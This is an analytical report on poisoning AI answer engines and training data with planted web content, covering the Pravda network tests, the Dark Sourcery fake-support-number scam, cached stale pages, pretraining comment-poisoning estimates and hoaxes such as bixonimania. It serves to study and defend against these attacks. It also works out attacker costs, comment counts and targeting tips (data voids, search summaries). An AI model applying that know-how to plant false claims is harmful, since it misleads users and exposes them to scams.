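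These numbers don't show how many posts on a bad platform equal one on a good platform. Adding posts takes time, so if an engine cited something after the twentieth post, the cause may have been the extra days rather than the extra posts. A week is also a short trial for a self-hosted site, as Makosiewicz's trouble with Gemini showed.

All 40 posts were on one site, so the result doesn't show what 40 separate sites would have achieved. But it suggests that an attacker should try a popular platform before paying for domains.

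### When another domain helps

The benefit of another domain depends on how independent it is of the others. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of getting a particular claim into an answer. If the sites succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of 150 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ = 95%

Sites that copy the same articles are not independent, because a search engine may treat them as duplicates. If Google reduced the 150 copies to five distinct pages, the chance would fall to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, but the attacker would still pay for 150 domains.

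A language model could cheaply reword each copy, which might get more of them past a duplicate check. But an engine that avoids obscure new sites would still avoid all the copies.

If several sites repeat a claim, a model may take them for separate sources that agree, as it may with the planted texts in PoisonedRAG. A network of 150 sites can also keep running after losing any one of them.

A network may gain most from covering more subjects instead of repeating one claim. Among 3.6 million articles, some will contain names or details that no reputable outlet has mentioned. Each of these is a small data void, a topic with no reputable coverage, and the network already has a page on it. Such a network might appear in answers to very specific questions while having almost no effect on answers about widely reported events.

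### Did the network change the answers?

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that Pravda sites had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers, and NewsGuard concluded that the network was succeeding.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reached a very different conclusion. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and for counting some answers that had labelled the claim as disinformation.

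In April 2025, they ran their own test, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five came from NewsGuard, three were about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had already debunked, and five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

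Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign, but about ten presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which still gives the network some credibility.

The links were concentrated in the narrow questions:

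| Type of question | Answers | Answers linking to Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Specific Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |
| NewsGuard's questions | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, its sites would appear for all kinds of questions. The sites appeared only for narrow ones, so the researchers blame data voids. But the 96 answers in the last row come from only three questions, so adding a few more about famous falsehoods could change the result.

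The two explanations also overlap. An operator who publishes thousands of obscure stories fills data voids, intentionally or not, and would produce the pattern in the table. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how disinformation can exploit these voids once a story has spread through fringe outlets. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids to influence chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. Their results are evidence against a broad influence on answers, but can't show whether the narrow influence was deliberate.

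Neither test can settle whether Pravda articles have affected the models' training, because a false claim without a link could also come from a page that the chatbot retrieved but didn't cite. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Gemini gave about two-thirds of the answers that supported false claims, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot. The number of links to the network is therefore a poor measure of how many false claims chatbots repeat, and vice versa.

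The network's survival isn't strong evidence that it works, either. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A funder who sees a report that a third of chatbot answers repeat the network's stories may be satisfied, even if ordinary users never ask the questions that produced those answers.

NewsGuard's later results are harder to connect to any one network. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, as more of them began to search the web.

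Part of the increase therefore comes from the tools answering more questions. The share of answers containing a false claim rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. The share of all questions answered without the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. Web search seems to have exposed users to both more falsehoods and more accurate answers.

### How NPR's questions differed

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR published a more favourable result in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots tested rejected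 that premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately, and reached the right conclusion. NPR called an answer "muddled" if it did only some of this. For instance, Meta AI accepted a false story about wounded Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

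| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 15 stories spread by Pravda | 13 questions, mostly narrow | 15 recent stories from three countries |
| Systems | 10 chatbots | 4 chatbots | 6 chatbots |
| Result | 33% repeated the claim | 5% supported the claim | About 25% failed to debunk it fully |

The headlines differ more than the numbers. NewsGuard's 33% led to a warning that propaganda had "infected" AI tools, while NPR's failure rate of about 25% led to the conclusion that chatbots did surprisingly well. NPR's 25% includes muddled answers, so the share that simply repeated a falsehood was lower. The chatbots in NPR's test were also more than a year newer, and any improvement could come from the models, the questions or the scoring.

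The 5% from Alyukov and colleagues is the outlier. Stricter scoring probably accounts for some of the gap, since they counted only answers that supported the claim. Their choice of chatbots may also matter. Easier subjects can't fully explain the gap, because ten of their 13 questions were narrow or came from NewsGuard.

NPR's stories had already spread on websites and social media, and NewsGuard had fact-checked each one, so they were a test of contested subjects more than of subjects with little coverage. The results fit a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

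Unlike the other two tests, NPR's also compared the chatbots with ordinary search. NPR counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By a similarly strict definition, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. An attacker might therefore have more success targeting a search summary than a chatbot, even on the same subject.

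Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context. The first objection applies to all three tests, which estimate what happens when someone asks about a particular false story but not how many people ask.

### Fake phone numbers on other people's websites

In September 2026, Israeli security researchers described a campaign, which they named Dark Sourcery, that plants false contact details in AI answers to questions about how to reach companies such as airlines and banks. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews gave out fake support numbers, email addresses and login pages. The campaign targeted customers of 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Bank of America.

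The researchers built a system that checked AI answers and their sources. It recorded an attack when an answer contained false contact details and relied on a page apparently made to spread them. They found tens of thousands of malicious pages, or at least 50 per brand on average.

Many of these pages were on sites that the scammers didn't own. They used Medium, GitHub Pages, Google Sites and YouTube video descriptions, and placed material, especially PDF files, on university and government websites. This avoids most of the cost of running domains and may also give the pages the advantage that Guerra and colleagues' old domain had with Gemini.

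Dark Sourcery also shows that false claims can reach answers about well-known companies. Delta publishes its own contact details, so the subject is hardly a data void. But the scammers targeted questions people ask in urgent situations, such as a cancelled flight or a blocked account, and a company's official pages may match those questions less closely. Gizmodo reported that the security company Aurascape had found an earlier campaign of the same kind in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

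Unlike a propaganda network, a scam can recover its costs from its victims. People who call the fake number reach a convincing call centre, which overcharges them or steals their login or card details. If a scammer made $100 from each victim, 165 victims would cover the $16,500 cost of the 150 domains.

The researchers didn't get the false details every time they repeated a question. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), which relies on the magazine Israel Defense, says OpenAI closed their report because it could not reproduce the results consistently. Google replied that misinformation of this kind falls outside its programme for reporting security flaws.

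Repeating a question a few times is a poor test for an attack that works only some of the time. If a fake number appeared in 5% of answers, someone who asked ten times would have a 60% chance of never seeing it, but about 500 of 10,000 customers who each asked once would see it.

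## How long does a claim outlast the page it came from?

Doubao was still citing posts about an invented concept when the test ended, four days after Liu and colleagues had deleted them all. Other evidence suggests that a leftover copy of a page can last from half an hour to more than a week. A copy in training data could last for years.

The times vary because deleting a page removes only one copy of it. If the author of the red-aircraft page takes it down, the search index still holds the text until a crawler returns and finds the page missing. Google typically revisits a known page after about 30 days, so if the deletion falls at a random point between two visits, the average wait is about 15 days. An AI service may also have a copy from an earlier live fetch, and that copy expires on a separate schedule. Another website may have copied the text, and that copy has its own address and index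 entry. A crawler may also have saved the page for a training dataset, and deleting the page later doesn't remove it from that dataset.

An answer engine can repeat the claim for as long as it still uses any copy of it, so how long the claim lasts depends on which copy disappears last.

Sometimes the page itself is hard to remove. In the $14 purchase, the seller published the 13 posts from accounts that Liu and colleagues did not control. When they wanted the posts taken down, they could only ask the seller and the platforms. Someone who pays for a false claim may be unable to withdraw it.

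### Four days after deletion

The deletion test used the 27 posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the split keyboard and the future of junior programmers. Liu and colleagues asked their daily questions on Day 11, then deleted all the posts and continued asking until Day 15. They planned to collect 600 answers after the deletion, 20 from each engine on each subject.

Citations fell after the posts were deleted but did not stop. Doubao kept citing the deleted posts about the invented concept, and several other engines occasionally cited deleted posts. Citations of the opinion posts had disappeared by Day 12. Qwen had been the main engine citing the keyboard posts before the deletion. Afterwards, Doubao and Yuanbao cited them, although Yuanbao had not done so in the first week.

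Yuanbao's late citations must have relied on copies made before the pages were deleted, because an engine can't discover a page that no longer exists. The researchers suggest stored pages, a slow index update or other out-of-date search data, but they could not see which of these each engine used. Copies on other websites can't explain these citations, since the researchers counted only links to their own posts.

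In the test, claims outlasted their pages by at least four days on Doubao. This result tells us very little about how long a copy typically lasts, partly because there were nine posts about each subject. If copies lasted two days on average and disappeared at a constant rate, a single copy would have a 14% chance of lasting four days, but there would be a 73% chance that at least one of nine did. The result is also consistent with an average of a year, in which case Doubao would almost certainly still have had some copies on Day 15.

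A lack of citations from an engine is also weak evidence that the claim has gone. An engine that cited nothing in its 20 answers on a subject could still have a true citation rate of up to 14%.

The disappearance of the opinion posts is more informative. At the rates measured in the first week, engines would have cited those posts in about 11 answers over the four days, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. However, the citations may have started to decline before the deletion. A better test would be to delete a randomly chosen half of the posts and leave the rest online, to separate the effect of deletion from changes that would have happened anyway.

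A link to a deleted post doesn't prove that the answer repeated the false claim. The results reported after deletion are counts of links, not of markers. If an answer does repeat the claim, a reader who follows the link finds no page to check it against.

Answer engines also cite dead pages that nobody planted. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the URLs that ten models had cited. When a URL didn't work, they checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to see whether the page had ever existed. Depending on the model, 0% to 6.6% of the cited URLs belonged to real pages that had since gone offline. OpenAI's deep-research agent had the highest share.

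Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the models search a partly out-of-date index. That is plausible, but they checked answers that other researchers had collected earlier, so some pages may have disappeared after the model cited them. A model can also reproduce an old address from its training data. The archive may also be missing some dead pages, especially short-lived ones like a planted post, and Rao and colleagues would then have classified their addresses as invented.

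### Answers from stored copies

Chen and colleagues could measure stored copies more precisely because they controlled both the test pages and the server. Each page contained secret codes, which they replaced whenever they changed the page. They first asked an AI service about a page so that its software would fetch a copy. They then changed the page, waited, and asked for a code. If the answer contained an old code, the service had used the old version. They could also check the server's log to see whether the service had requested the page again.

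A separate check compared answers with eight public counters, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain. These counters only rise, so the number in an answer shows how old the information is. The check queried each service about the counters every 45 minutes for about three days.

| Service | When answers began to reflect a changed test page | Typical delay on public counters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After about 30 minutes | About 1 hour |
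| xAI | After a day or more | About 8 hours |
| Anthropic | After a day or more | About 11 hours |
| Google | Not measured | Almost none |

Some copies lasted much longer. Anthropic's service kept HTML test pages for more than three days. It also repeatedly answered questions about one public counter from a copy that was more than ten days old, although the page carried an instruction not to store it. When Google tried and failed to fetch a page, its answers were sometimes more than a day out of date.

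In about 60% of follow-up questions, OpenAI's service requested the updated page but still answered from the old one. These answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), as if the model had never received the new page. Chen and colleagues suggest that the service answers from its stored copy and uses the new fetch to update that copy for the next question. If so, the service could repeat a false claim to one more user after downloading the corrected page.

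A stored copy can also reach people who never asked about the original page. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reused stored pages across separate customer accounts. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat did so every time, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for each question. Repeated questions about a page did not make OpenAI or xAI keep its copy longer, so an attacker couldn't use them to prolong the storage of a deleted page.

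Qwen's behaviour fits the deletion test, in which it stopped citing the keyboard posts after they were deleted. But the two experiments took place about six months apart, and Chen and colleagues gave the services an exact address instead of letting them search. They also did not test Doubao, the engine that most clearly kept citing deleted posts.

The researchers also tested changed pages rather than deleted ones. A service that still has a usable copy of a deleted page doesn't need to request the page again, so it wouldn't detect the deletion. If it does request the page, it may store the error. After the researchers repaired a broken page, Anthropic's service kept reporting an error for as long as they watched, which was up to about 11 hours. A stored error would help keep a deleted claim out of answers, provided no earlier copy was still in use.

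### Why the count of stale answers is too low

Chen and colleagues also looked for old copies of 90 busy homepages, where they couldn't insert codes. For each homepage, they chose a fixed line just above text that often changed and asked the service to quote the words after it. They asked once with the normal address and once with a random tag added to the address, which forced a new fetch. They counted an answer as stale only if the tagged address produced the current text and the normal address did not.

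This rule misses many answers that came from old copies of a page. Between 13% and 46% of answers, depending on the service, included a statement that the model couldn't read the page. Other answers paraphrased the text or quoted the wrong part. If the tagged question failed for any of these reasons, the researchers could not call the normal answer stale.

Anthropic's service reports when it fetched each page, so the rule for labelling answers stale could be checked. The researchers had labelled 20 of its answers stale. About 76% of such labels were correct, but the rule found only half of the stale answers. At those rates, the true number was closer to 30. The fetch times also showed that 65% of Anthropic's answers used a copy more than an hour old, and 7% used one more than a week old.

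For the other services, the homepage test couldn't distinguish old answers from ordinary mistakes. OpenAI gave ten stale answers, but in nine other cases the normal question produced the current text and the forced new fetch did not. The counters are better evidence for those services, since a number from three hours ago is easy to recognise.

Website owners can do little about old copies. A page can carry an instruction that limits how long others may reuse a stored copy of it, but OpenAI and xAI ignored every version tested. Anthropic began to obey the strictest version on the test pages in October 2026, though not consistently on other pages. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface can request a fresh copy, but ordinary users can't, and they can't tell from the answer how old the copy is.

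### Pages that fade without being deleted

A claim may also drop out of answers while its page is still online. Chen and Koudas measured how much citation patterns changed over 90 days, using daily questions about US home internet. They divided the period into six 14-day windows and counted how often each engine cited each page in each window. They compared pages only with others on the same website, so that a popular site wouldn't make all its pages look stable.

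The measure is the share of the differences in citation counts between pages that two time windows have in common. Suppose an engine cites one page on a site 30 times in two weeks and another page twice. The two windows have much in common if the gap is similar in a later window, and little if the second page has caught up. A score of 100% would mean that the pattern repeated exactly, and 0% would mean that the earlier counts did not help to predict the later ones.

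Even within one window, the score was only 63% to 67%, because some citations depend on chance. It then fell over time:

| Time between windows | ChatGPT | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 40% | 47% | 22% |
| Ten weeks | 14% | 29% | 0% |

Dividing by about 65% roughly corrects for chance. By that estimate, 62% of ChatGPT's stable pattern remained after two weeks and 22% after ten weeks. For Gemini, the figures were 72% and 45%.

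These percentages measure how closely pages' popularity in one period matched their popularity in the other, so ChatGPT's 14% doesn't mean that it still cited 14% of the pages after ten weeks. An engine could cite every page in both periods and still score 0% if the pages it cited most in one were cited no more than the rest in the other. The ten-week figures come from a single pair of windows, the first and the last. Perplexity's are especially uncertain because 96% of its answers contained no citations.

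Chen and Koudas attribute the turnover to engines writing new queries for every answer and to search results changing over the weeks. The results of ChatGPT searches they recorded in late September and early October explained 42% of the differences in citations from the last days of the study, but only 14% of those from the first two weeks. A page's age seems to matter much less. Older pages received slightly fewer citations, but the effect failed one of the researchers' five reliability tests.

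Turnover can also bring a page back. An engine may go a week without citing a planted page and then cite it, as Yuanbao did with the keyboard posts, so a gap of that length doesn't prove that the claim has gone for good.

A planted page about an invented subject would probably disappear from AI answers more slowly than a page about home internet, because it has few competitors. Nobody has tested this over ten weeks, and the citations of some pages changed within five days even in Guerra and colleagues' data voids.

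For a contested subject, the initial price of an attack is a poor guide to its full cost because turnover may force an attacker to keep publishing if the claim is to appear for a whole quarter. This might partly explain why sellers charge listed companies by the month or the quarter.

### From a web comment to a model's memory

Training data is the one place where a claim could outlast every search index. A training crawler saves a page as it looks on the day of the visit. If a moderator deletes a false comment from the page a week later, the comment stays in the saved copy, which developers can reuse for years to train new models.

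Most text on the web never reaches a model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. On saved copies of the pages with comments, they replaced real comments with false ones. They then processed the pages with the software used to prepare Dolma 3, the training data for the open model OLMo 3.

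| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The comment survives when software extracts the page's text | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The overall estimate is therefore about 0.13%. Although the researchers call their method HalfLife, this figure is a probability of inclusion, not a length of time.

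An attacker could improve these odds by choosing pages carefully. The 0.13% estimate is for a page picked at random, and most pages have no comments. For a page with comments, the estimate is about 4%. For an English page with comments, it would be about 10%, assuming English pages always pass the language filter and do as well as other pages at the remaining stages.

The estimate is too high in other ways. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so no moderator or spam filter had a chance to remove their comments. Only about 23% of the pages with comments allowed people to post without an account. Other developers may also use stricter filters than those for Dolma 3.

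Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In one test of this method, 65% of ordinary sentences falsely claiming that one product was better than another survived, compared with only about 1% of attacks made from random characters or exact repetition.

### Does the model repeat it?

A model won't necessarily learn a claim that gets into its training data. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a new sentence when it favoured the promoted company. An unbiased model would score about 50%.

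The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. It favored the promoted company 52.5% of the time without planted text and 63.7% when planted text made up 0.001% of its training data. Instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of helpful and safe answers, reduced this difference from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. At the highest share of planted text, 0.1%, tuning reduced it from 19 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning at that share, so tuning seems to work better on larger models, at least up to 1.3 billion parameters.

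Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training data, was large compared with a typical planted claim. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose was 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of roughly 50 tokens each. At the 4% rate, an attacker would have to post about 250,000 comments to get that many into the data.

A smaller number might be enough for some attacks. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which 250 documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger phrase, regardless of model size. At the 4% rate, that would take about 6,300 comments. A false claim might need more documents because, unlike a backdoor's unusual trigger phrase, it may have to compete with everything else in the training data about its subject. Neither experiment tested whether a model would retain an invented fact such as Prof. Nato's theory of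 red aircraft.

Models repeat stored information about better-known names. In Chen and Koudas's study, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, none of the pages it cited named that brand 46% of the time. Without web search, ChatGPT's model recommended the large internet providers in answers to 61% to 72% of relevant questions, but little-known software vendors in 2% to 16%. Gemini's model named the same small vendors in 60% to 96%, so a claim about an obscure subject might disappear from one company's model and remain in another's.

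## How long does a claim survive after it has been exposed?

DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, took at most two days to correct an AI answer reporting that Donald Trump had died of rabies, once the press had noticed it. Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, still listed an imaginary hula-hooping police officer after the journalist who invented her had described the trick in a BBC article. Exposing a falsehood doesn't change any index by itself. It gives other people a reason to act, and they can respond in four ways:

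| Response | Who can do it | What is known about its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the page | The author, the platform or web host, sometimes a court | Answers may draw on old copies for days afterwards |
| Demote or block the site | The search engine or the answer engine's operator | Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in the month NewsGuard exposed them, but found the same network elsewhere |
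| Patch one answer | The answer engine's operator | Two days at most for DuckDuckGo |
| Publish a correction | Anyone | Days in some of Full Fact's tests, no effect in others |

Acceptance of a false claim may not fall when the attacker stops publishing. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated a campaign in which one AI agent published false articles on an artificial web and other agents read and discussed them. The researchers removed the fabricating agent after five rounds but left its articles up. In one set of runs with the model Qwen3-8B, the other agents' acceptance of the claim was 95.5% both before the removal and five rounds later, compared with 95.7% when the fabricating agent continued. The agents also kept their own memories, so the simulation can't separate the effect of the articles from that of earlier conversations.

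### Hot dogs and hula hoops

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes spending 20 minutes writing an article that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It cited a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, the article appeared in Google's and ChatGPT's answers. Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not.

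Some answers described the article as possibly a joke. Germain added "this is not satire" to it, and for a while the answers seemed to treat it as more serious. An attacker who still controls the page can therefore edit it in response to such doubts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early or mid-February | Germain publishes the hot-dog page |
| Less than 24 hours later | Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeat the claim |
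| 18 February | The BBC publishes his account of the experiment |
| 25 February | Grok describes the page as deliberately fake |
| Some time after 18 February | AI Overviews still repeats his second invention, about hula hoops |

The Grok answer comes from a reader's comment on *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a blog post in which the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the BBC article. The post appeared at 7:01 a.m. and the comment at 10:42 a.m. The answer still began by calling Germain the "current reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion", but it explained the experiment and listed outlets that had covered it, including Schneier's blog. If the reader copied the answer faithfully, Grok had found a page less than four hours old. But the BBC had exposed the hoax a week earlier, so the comment doesn't show when Grok's answers first changed.

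Germain had planted a second page, about the traffic police who were best at hula-hooping. He discussed it in a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, recorded after the BBC article appeared. The presenter searched Google during the interview, and the AI Overview described Officer Maria "The Spinner" Rodriguez of Miami, who could supposedly direct traffic while spinning three hoops.

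By then, Germain had contacted Google about his experiment and had mentioned the hula-hoop test in the BBC article, but Google evidently had not removed his site from AI Overviews. The amount of coverage probably explains the difference between the two claims. Several outlets wrote about the hot dogs, so a search on that subject returned explanations of the hoax. The hula hoops got only a brief mention in an article about something else, so Germain's false page remained the best match for searches about them.

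### How a debunking can help the claim

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to replace Germain as champion with her own page about a later contest in Paris, but an AI answer still named Germain. He couldn't remember whether the answer came from Google or ChatGPT. He thinks her attempt failed mainly because the BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article also explained that it was false. This is a guess, and her page may have failed for another reason, such as slow indexing.

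The guess is plausible because journalists often begin an article about a hoax by retelling it. The BBC article opens with "It's official. I can eat more hot dogs than any tech journalist on Earth." *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) does the same with the rabies story. Its first sentence reports the deaths of Trump and Vice President JD Vance as fact, and only the second attributes the news to DuckDuckGo's AI. The first sentence is 25 words long, about the length of the search snippets in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. An engine given only such a snippet would get the false claim without the correction, although the snippet would normally come with the headline, which contains the words "Mistakenly Claims".

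Suppose five pages match a question. Two clearly deny the claim in the part the engine reads, and the other three repeat it or leave its truth unclear. An engine that reads two of the five at random will miss both denials 30% of the time (3/5 × 2/4), while one that reads four will always find at least one. Coverage of a hoax is therefore more likely to correct an engine that reads several full pages than one that relies on a couple of snippets.

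A model that sees a denial may still ignore it. The pages about bixonimania, an invented disease, contained their own denials from the start.

### A disease that lasted two years

In 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a condition called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly discolours the eyelids. She and her team described it in blog posts and in two preprints, which are research papers posted online before peer review.

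The papers were an obvious joke to anyone who read them. The researcher told Scientific American (*This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*) that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up. The acknowledgements thanked colleagues for the use of a laboratory on the Starship Enterprise.

The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026) gives the dates of the early answers, and the American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) describes the later ones.

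| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team publishes the blog posts |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes bixonimania as a rare condition |
| Late April and early May 2024 | The team posts the two preprints |
| 27 April 2024 | Perplexity states that one person in 90,000 has it |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT calls it probably made up, then days later presents it as a proposed medical condition |
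| 30 March 2026 | The medical journal Cureus retracts a paper that had cited the hoax |
| 7 April 2026 | The journal Nature reports the experiment |

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show students how text from the web gets into a model's training data. The dates fit web search better than training, since Copilot gave its answer within weeks of the first blog posts and developers usually take months to train and release a model. But Copilot's answer is weak evidence of either route, because it called the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", which a model could generate about any unfamiliar name in a question. Gemini's answer that blue light caused the condition is stronger evidence, because the planted pages contained that detail.

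When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms in early tests, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They brought up bixonimania, the invented disease, after she had ruled those out and mentioned her screen time. A user who asked about bixonimania by name would have seen the false claim much sooner.

The March 2026 answers came before Nature's report, so they show how long the claim lasted without wide publicity. ChatGPT's answer changed within days. In the same month, a Copilot answer described bixonimania as not a widely recognised diagnosis but still cited articles and case reports as evidence for it. A single sceptical answer is therefore weak evidence that a claim has disappeared from AI answers.

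The claim became harder to dislodge when a peer-reviewed paper cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes this made the disease look more real to language models. The journal's notice, *Retraction: Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis* (2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision.

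The notice doesn't include the disease's name, "bixonimania", so someone who searches for that word may never find the notice. A correction can fill a data void only if it uses the terms that people search for.

Nature's report did use the invented disease's name, and so did the many articles that followed. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the preprint server has since taken down both papers, and the hoax has its own Wikipedia page. A search for the name should now return mostly explanations of the experiment. Several AI systems gave corrected answers after Nature's report, but how quickly they changed is unknown. The removal of the papers and the new coverage also came close together, so it is hard to tell which helped more.

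### The president's death from rabies

The rabies story came from r/poisonai, a Reddit community founded in January 2026 whose members post absurd falsehoods hoping that AI systems will repeat them. The Russian security news site SecurityLab reports in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026) that members posted fake tributes, forged screenshots and comments that treated Vance's death as real. A similar story about Trump then appeared on WKNA49, a website posing as a local news outlet.

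The disguise also worked on a human reader, since Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* described WKNA49 as an official news channel. The article dated the story to 7 June, but that is also the date of Trump's supposed death, so the website may have published the story later.

DuckDuckGo's false answer lasted no more than about two days after the press exposed it, although it could have been available for up to 18 days before that. The technology site Futurism revealed the answer, and Dellinger wrote about it on 25 June. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), the answer cited WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its Search Assist feature, that it had fixed the result and that it planned further updates. SecurityLab had reported the fix by the morning of 27 June.

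DuckDuckGo's AI tools use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. Two days is too short to retrain any of them, so DuckDuckGo must have changed something in its own search or answer software. It might have blocked WKNA49, reranked its sources or suppressed that one answer. These changes would affect the next hoax very differently, but DuckDuckGo didn't make clear in its statement which it chose.

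A fix by one company doesn't help users of another. Brave's AI search also repeated the story that Vance had died. A Brave spokesperson told reporters that no search engine, with or without AI, could be an "oracle of truth", and that users should check sources.

Reddit took no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews (*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, 2026) that the community was clearly satire and so wouldn't generally count as misleading under Reddit's policy. That is a reasonable view of how people would read it, but an answer engine may retrieve a single post without the jokes around it, and the community can still plant another story. When AdNews reported on the case in August, DuckDuckGo's answer still appeared to be correct.

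This repair was probably unusually fast, because an AI answer that announces a president's death is easy to recognise as false and attracts reporters. The Israeli researchers who reported Dark Sourcery's fake phone numbers to OpenAI had more difficulty.

### Before and after a fact-check

These cases are all famous hoaxes, so they don't show what an ordinary correction achieves. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing this in February 2026. Its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before they published their article and again afterwards.

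Most of the questions were about images and videos already circulating, such as an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. Full Fact was studying how chatbots handle falsehoods in general, not pages that an attacker had planted to influence them. The test is still useful here because each claim was clearly exposed on the date its fact-check was published.

In the first five months, Full Fact found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six afterwards. Several models could make the same error, so the 33 found before publication cover 60 wrong answers. Grok gave 23 of these, the three Gemini models 28 and ChatGPT nine.

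Some answers improved after fact-checks came out. Every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture later rejected it. Grok had described an AI-generated picture of burning ambulances as real, but later gave the correct answer and cited Full Fact's article. Such a citation is good evidence that the fact-check caused the change.

Other answers stayed wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted a fake picture of Earth from the Artemis II space mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power station. Grok had also attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact-check, it dropped the remark but denied that he was the mayor.

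Full Fact doesn't give a correction rate. Of the 60 wrong answers, it describes about ten as later corrected and six as repeated, but it doesn't give the outcome for the other 44. The share that was corrected could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if all 44 stayed wrong, to 90%, if all 44 were corrected. On timing, Full Fact says only that some models gave correct answers "days later".

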